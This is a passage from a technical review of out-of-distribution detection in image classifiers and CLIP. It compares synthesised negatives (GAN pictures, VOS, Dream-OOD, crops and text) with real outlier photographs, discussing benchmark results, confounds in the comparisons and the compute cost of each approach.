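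Few-shot training also adds noise through the choice of training photographs and the random starting values. LoCoOp is useful for estimating this noise because many groups have tested it. Its average FPR95 ranged from 28.4% to 30.6% across six sets of 16-shot experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and from 31.2% to 35.5% across seven sets of one-shot experiments, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Some of this variation comes from differences in scoring and software. If two equally good methods varied as much as LoCoOp, a single result for each could easily differ by two points with 16 images per class and by four points with one. Comparisons within one study can be more precise if both methods train on the same photographs.

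Repeated runs can show how much of a gain is noise. At least three groups report them: Tao and colleagues for NPOS, Park and colleagues for their text outliers, and Cai and colleagues for few-shot prompt learning. The ID-like results are single figures without a measure of spread. This matters little for ID-like's 22-point lead over MCM on iNaturalist, but a different choice of four photographs per class could have reversed its 0.7-point lead on Places.

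## Synthesised negatives compared with real outlier exposure

Synthetic negatives save the work of collecting real outliers, but it is hard to tell from published results whether they make detection better or worse. Most studies compare complete methods that differ in more than the source of their negatives.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of synthesised negatives with real outliers isolates the effect of the negatives only if everything else is the same, including the model, its starting weights, the known images, the loss and the detection score. Any of these can matter more than the negatives. For example, changing only the score changed ID-like's FPR95 by 23 points.

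The right number of each kind of negative depends on the purpose of the comparison. Using equal numbers shows which kind improves the detector more per image. A user with limited time and labour would rather know which kind gives the better detector for the same effort, counting the work of generating images or of gathering and cleaning photographs. Unequal numbers are often a minor problem, since 50,000 web images worked almost as well as many more in the original outlier exposure experiments.

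A group that develops a synthetic method will have tuned the loss weight and other settings for its own negatives, so reusing those settings with real photographs can easily favour the synthetic method. Both kinds of negatives should get the same number of tuning runs, judged on validation images that appear in none of the tests.

Real outliers used in training also must not share classes with the out-of-distribution test data. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark allowed this overlap, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues ruled it out in OpenOOD v1.5. For the CIFAR datasets, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, removed 203 related to CIFAR classes and kept the other 597 as outliers. When 200 ImageNet classes are known, the remaining 800 serve as outliers.

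OpenOOD v1.5 has no real outliers for training when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are known. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect images that do not overlap with the test classes, and they knew of no method using real outliers that had succeeded at this scale. They also left out VOS and NPOS because training them on ImageNet exceeded their computing resources. The benchmark therefore cannot compare synthesised negatives with real outliers on the known classes that most CLIP studies use.

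### GAN pictures and web photographs

The 2018 experiments that introduced outlier exposure included a comparison with synthetic outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. This GAN also learned to generate pictures near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier learned to give them low confidence.

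| Known classes | Measure | No outliers | GAN pictures | GAN pictures, then web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

FPR95 here uses the reverse convention, measuring how many known images are wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. GAN images raised AUROC by about two points, and web photographs raised it by about eight more. The network was the same throughout, and one trained model was evaluated on all the test sets. In the earlier GAN work, a separate network was tuned for each test set, which requires knowing the unfamiliar images in advance.

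The network in the last column had already trained on GAN images before it was fine-tuned on photographs, so the column measures the effect of adding real images to synthetic ones, not replacing them. Adding them helps a great deal. Real images alone would probably do as well, since using photographs without a GAN gave a similar AUROC on CIFAR-10.

The GAN was also a weak baseline. In Du and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, GAN-made outliers gave an FPR95 of 87.4%, worse than the 80.2% of the energy score with no outliers. Accuracy on the known classes fell from 79.0% to 70.1%.

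VOS, which samples its negatives in feature space, has also lost clearly to real images. The 2023 experiments on shifting the pixels of real outliers included both VOS and ordinary outlier exposure, with these FPR95 figures:

| Known classes | VOS | Real outliers | Real outliers, some with shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.3 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9 | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 61.9 | 60.1 |

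All three methods used the same type of network, but VOS has its own loss, so the methods differ in more than their negatives. The CIFAR tests also include a resized version of the LSUN scene collection, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from OpenOOD because its visible artefacts make detection trivial. Still, the 43-point gap on CIFAR-100 is too large to dismiss. The last column shows that synthesis can also build on a real collection, though this adds only two or three points.

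### Generated near-OOD images as outliers

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a GAN to make pictures that look like the known images but show none of the known classes. They wanted harder test sets, and then tried the pictures as training outliers too. Their generator minimises

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_p\, d(x, \hat{x}) - \lambda_s\, I(\hat{x}), \qquad I(\hat{x}) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

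where $\hat{x}$ is the generated picture and $x$ a training image. The distance $d$ compares the two in the feature layers of a trained network, so it is small when they look alike. $I$ measures disagreement among $T$ classifiers. $H$ is the entropy, $p_t$ contains the class shares from classifier $t$, and $\bar{p}$ is their average.

Suppose one classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.9 for husky and 0.1 for beagle, and another gives the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each breed, with an entropy of 0.69. Each classifier's own entropy is 0.33, so $I$, the difference, is 0.37. If both classifiers give 0.5 for each breed, $I$ is zero because their predictions match, even though both are uncertain. Disagreement between classifiers is therefore a better sign of an unfamiliar image than uncertainty between two known classes.

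For CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues kept pictures whose disagreement was between 0.4 and 0.8, to exclude both known classes and images too far from them. The equivalent pictures for ImageNet contain pieces of known objects in the wrong arrangement, so they show no recognisable object.

They then trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with the flat-prediction loss, changing only the outlier set. Tiny ImageNet was the one test collection that none of the networks had used as outliers:

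| Outliers | ResNet-50, AUROC | ResNet-50, accuracy | Wide ResNet, AUROC | Wide ResNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 79.5 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| Generated | 84.4 | 78.8 | 85.6 | 79.9 |

The generated pictures did best with both networks. They also beat CIFAR-10 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, and beat house numbers when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, they led CIFAR-10 by 1.3 points with one network and 2.7 with the other. The smaller lead could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because the results agree across networks and test sets.

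This 2022 comparison keeps the model and loss fixed, but its two collections of real outliers are poor. One shows only digits and the other only ten kinds of object, and the 2018 experiments had already shown that CIFAR-10 outliers hardly help a CIFAR-100 classifier. In 2018, a large, varied collection outperformed a weak generator. The 2022 generator was better, but it outperformed only these two narrow collections, so neither result shows how a good generator compares with a good collection.

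The generated images also took much more preparation. Mukhoti and colleagues trained six classifiers to measure disagreement and searched over eleven values of $\lambda_s$, training a GAN for each.

### Dream-OOD and 300,000 real images

Du and colleagues tested a much stronger generator against a more varied collection. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and the same training configuration, they compared 100,000 Dream-OOD pictures with 300,000 real images that show none of the CIFAR-100 classes:

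| Negatives | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 generated pictures | 40.31 | 90.15 |
| 300,000 real images | 54.32 | 91.34 |

The generated pictures win by 14.0 points on FPR95 and lose by 1.2 on AUROC. Both results can be correct, because FPR95 describes a single threshold and AUROC averages over all of them. If $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts a share $t$ of known images, then

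$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt$$

and FPR95 is the value at $t = 0.95$.

Two hypothetical detectors show how a higher FPR95 can accompany a higher AUROC. With the first, 60 of 100 unfamiliar images score below every known image, and each of the other 40 outscores a quarter of the known images. Its FPR95 is 40%, and its AUROC is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 90.0%. With the second, 46 of the unfamiliar images score below every known image, and each of the other 54 outscores 16% of the known images. Its FPR95 is 54%, but its AUROC is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.84 = 91.4%. The second detector lets more unfamiliar images through, but their scores are closer to the threshold.

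A user willing to reject a fifth of the known images would prefer the second detector, which then accepts no unfamiliar images, while the first still accepts 40%. Real score distributions are smoother than this, but the published figures still imply that the detector trained on real images accepts fewer unfamiliar ones at some other thresholds. Du and colleagues say that Dream-OOD "can match or even outperform" real outliers, which is fair if FPR95 is the measure that matters.

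Both sides of the comparison used the same model, and the threefold difference in the number of images probably matters little. Tuning is a bigger concern. Du and colleagues weighted the outlier loss at 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on ImageNet-100, presumably to suit the generated images, and the best weight for real images may be different.

Neither kind of negative seems to have performed as well as it could in the Dream-OOD experiment. Better resizing alone lowered FPR95 by 15 points for pictures like Dream-OOD's, slightly more than the gap between generated and real negatives, and NCIS and BOOD reached about 11%. Real outliers scored 54.3% in this experiment but reached a much better 27.7% in the comparison with VOS, on similar but not identical test sets. The experiment shows that generated pictures can compete with a large real collection, but better preparation of either could change which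 does better.

### Swapping the negatives inside one CLIP method

All the comparisons so far concern ordinary classifiers. The closest to a controlled test with a vision-language model is an ablation in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which trains the same prompts on different negatives. The figures are FPR95, and an asterisk marks a test set from the same collection as the negatives:

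| Negatives | iNaturalist | Places | Texture | SUN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.6* | 41.6 | 81.3 | 40.1 | 41.1 |
| Places | 30.7 | 10.6* | 75.6 | 22.6 | 34.9 |
| Texture | 15.2 | 22.1 | 33.5* | 41.5 | 28.1 |
| SUN | 31.1 | 24.0 | 88.2 | 11.1* | 38.6 |
| Bird photographs | 60.9 | 59.4 | 48.6 | 78.4 | 61.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 52.2 | 80.5 | 34.0 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| Crops, 1-shot | 10.8 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 41.9 | 24.9 |
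| Crops, 4-shot | 1.6 | 20.8 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 16.4 |

The known classes are almost certainly 100 classes from ImageNet. The paper's introduction gives the four-shot AUROC of 96.66% as an ImageNet-1k result, but the main ImageNet-1k table has 94.36%. FPR95 on iNaturalist is also lower in the ablation, at 1.6% compared with 9.0%. Some of the paper's other ablations use 100 classes, which would explain both differences.

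The averages for real collections include a test set from the same source, which flatters them. Leaving that set out for the crops as well gives a fairer comparison:

| Real negatives | Real, other three test sets | 1-shot crops, same sets | 4-shot crops, same sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 54.3 | 29.7 | 21.3 |
| Places | 43.0 | 24.4 | 14.9 |
| Texture | 26.3 | 26.5 | 17.3 |
| SUN | 47.8 | 19.3 | 12.0 |

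Four-shot crops beat real outliers in every row by at least nine points. One-shot crops also beat them, except against Texture, where they tie. On SUN, however, negatives from Places did better than four-shot crops, with an FPR95 of 22.6% compared with 29.5%. This fits the weakness of crops on scenes, although known objects in both collections distort the figures.

The real negatives did suspiciously badly. Zeng and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 32.6% for untrained MCM with 100 ImageNet classes, though their selection of classes may differ. Three of the four real collections gave a worse average than this, even with their own test sets included. On Texture, training with photographs from the other three collections gave an FPR95 of 76% to 88%, compared with 41.2% for MCM. Real outliers normally improve a detector, so if training with them gives worse results than no training, the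 method's settings are probably unsuited to them.

The loss is one possible cause. ID-like minimises log S, which has no lower limit and has the strongest effect on negatives that the model already rejects. Photographs of plants or scenes are easy to separate from most objects, so they may keep changing the prompts long after the model has learned to reject them.

Cropping may also contribute. The positive examples are crops, so if the real negatives were whole photographs, the model could learn to treat whole photographs as unfamiliar. It could then misclassify the known test images, which are also whole photographs.

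How the images were selected is a third possibility. Bai and colleagues chose the photographs from the four related collections for their high softmax confidence. Chen and colleagues found that sorting outliers by difficulty can bring mislabelled negatives to the top. SUN and Places contain many known objects.

It is also unclear how many real photographs each row used, whereas the 12,800 negative crops come from four images for each of 100 classes. The ablation is good evidence that crops suit ID-like better than these collections do, but weaker evidence that crops are better negatives for CLIP in general. Pure noise had a lower average FPR95 than the bird photographs, so being real is not enough to make an image a good negative.

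In another test within CLIP, LAPT compared generated images with retrieved ones and got better results with the generated ones. But it also changed the source of its known-class images, so better training images for those classes could account for some of the difference.

### Text negatives and borrowed scores

Park and colleagues claim that text works much better than real outliers. With ImageNet-1k as the known data, captions gave an average FPR95 of 58.21%, compared with 73.80% for outlier exposure. They took the second figure from another group's paper, which used conventional image networks, whereas they used the captions to train a layer on CLIP's features. The two results therefore differ in the model and its training data as well as in the negatives.

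The size of the gap also depends on which method captions are compared with. DOE, a more recent method in the same table that also trains on outlier images, reached 59.83%, which reduces the gap from 15.6 points to 1.6. Captions were far better on iNaturalist (29.6% against 55.9%), and DOE was far better on Texture (34.7% against 79.3%).

Park and colleagues repeated their experiments with versions of CLIP that have a convolutional image encoder, to show that the architecture does not explain the gain. These experiments do not rule out CLIP's much larger training set as the explanation. Untrained MCM does better than all of these methods, with 42.74%.

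One of Park and colleagues' near-OOD tests shows how much the model can matter. They used the same known and unfamiliar classes in two separate experiments, with 20 ImageNet classes known and ten similar ones unfamiliar:

| Experiment | Negatives | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with existing methods | Outlier exposure baseline | 89.8 |
| Comparison with existing methods | Descriptions, on CLIP | 7.2 |
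| Swap on CLIP features | None | 21.5 |
| Swap on CLIP features | Photographs, average of four collections | 24.6 |
| Swap on CLIP features | Photographs, best collection | 13.6 |
| Swap on CLIP features | Class names, average of four collections | 16.1 |

In the first experiment, text descriptions appear to beat real outlier photographs by 83 points, but most of that gap disappears when the photographs also train a layer on CLIP's features. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than the negatives, most likely CLIP itself. Descriptions still do best, with a figure about six points lower than that of the best photographs. The comparison on CLIP features is fairer, despite its unequal training lengths.

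### Recent comparisons

Papers on newer methods tend to compare them with other synthetic methods. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026), which introduces another way of generating outliers near the boundary, compares its images with those of seven earlier synthesis methods, including VOS, NPOS, Dream-OOD and BOOD, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Li and colleagues compare SynOOD mainly with detectors such as NegLabel. That comparison tests the whole method, not whether generated negatives work better than photographs.

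Such comparisons show which synthetic method performs best, but they are of little use to someone who could download a suitable collection of real outliers. The swaps in ID-like (2024) and in Park and colleagues' experiments (2023) are the most direct evidence on CLIP among the studies discussed here.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) directly compares synthetic and real outliers for written text. Classifiers trained on synthetic outliers sometimes generalised better than those trained on real ones. Where they did not, more varied training data helped narrow the gap. For example, a model trained with toxic language and mathematics problems as outliers had a perfect FPR95 on programming tasks, which were absent from its training data. These language tasks have clearly separated topics, so the results are weak evidence about similar classes such as wolves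 and huskies, but they agree with the finding for images that variety matters.

### What each kind of negative costs

Du and colleagues give approximate times for their ImageNet-100 experiments, on graphics cards from 2018:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 8.2 |
| VOS | 8.2 |
| NPOS | 8.4 |
| GAN outliers | 13.4 |
| Dream-OOD | 26.8 |

Dream-OOD takes 8.2 hours to train the image encoder, 10.1 hours to generate 100,000 images and 8.5 hours to train the final classifier. Outlier exposure with an existing dataset needs only a stage similar to the last one, so Dream-OOD takes roughly three times as long. At the same speed, generating 1,000 images per class for all of ImageNet-1k would take about 100 hours, though newer hardware would shorten this.

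Real images lose their time advantage if someone first has to find and clean them. Filtering by category can be quick, as in the OpenOOD outlier sets, but it misses known objects in the background. When the list of known classes changes, someone also has to check the collection again, because some of the outliers may now belong to a known class. Synthetic methods have a similar problem, since Dream-OOD has to generate its images again for the new classes.

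Crops take much less compute. Four photographs for each of 100 classes produce about 100,000 crops, and CLIP only has to score each one once. Text takes even less, and it also made VOS much faster.

Synthetic negatives still require real data, but someone other than the user collects it. Dream-OOD generates outliers with Stable Diffusion, so it depends on the 5 billion captioned images used to train that model. This works for the user as long as the generator's training data covers the relevant kind of image. That data may include few medical scans or specialised machine parts, for which near outliers would be especially useful.

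*RODEO* (2025) argues that outlier exposure performs poorly when the outlier collection is far from the known images. Its method instead writes prompts for defective versions of the known objects, such as "broken screw", and uses CLIP to guide the generation of matching pictures. A filter then discards pictures that still look too much like the known class. Large collections of real defect photographs are rare, and general web photographs are a poor substitute, so synthesis has a practical advantage here, provided that the generator can draw the defect.

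*BootOOD* (2025) argues that having to accommodate a wide variety of real outliers may also reduce a classifier's accuracy on the known classes. Experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues give this claim little support, since real outliers reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points and generated ones by 0.5 to 0.7.

How the negatives are synthesised makes more difference. In Du and colleagues' ImageNet-100 experiments, accuracy was 87.6% without negatives, 87.5% with Dream-OOD or VOS, 85.4% with NPOS and 79.5% with GAN images.

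Adding negatives does not seem to reduce a frozen CLIP's accuracy. In Park and colleagues' swap experiment with 20 known classes, accuracy was 95.2% without negatives, 95.6% with photographs and 95.9% with class names. In street-scene object detection, however, outliers can lower precision on known objects. Ilyas and colleagues report an average precision of 42.2% without outliers, 42.0% with VOS and 40.6% with their painted-in objects, although the painted-in objects also raised the share of real road obstacles found from 25.5% to 85.2%.
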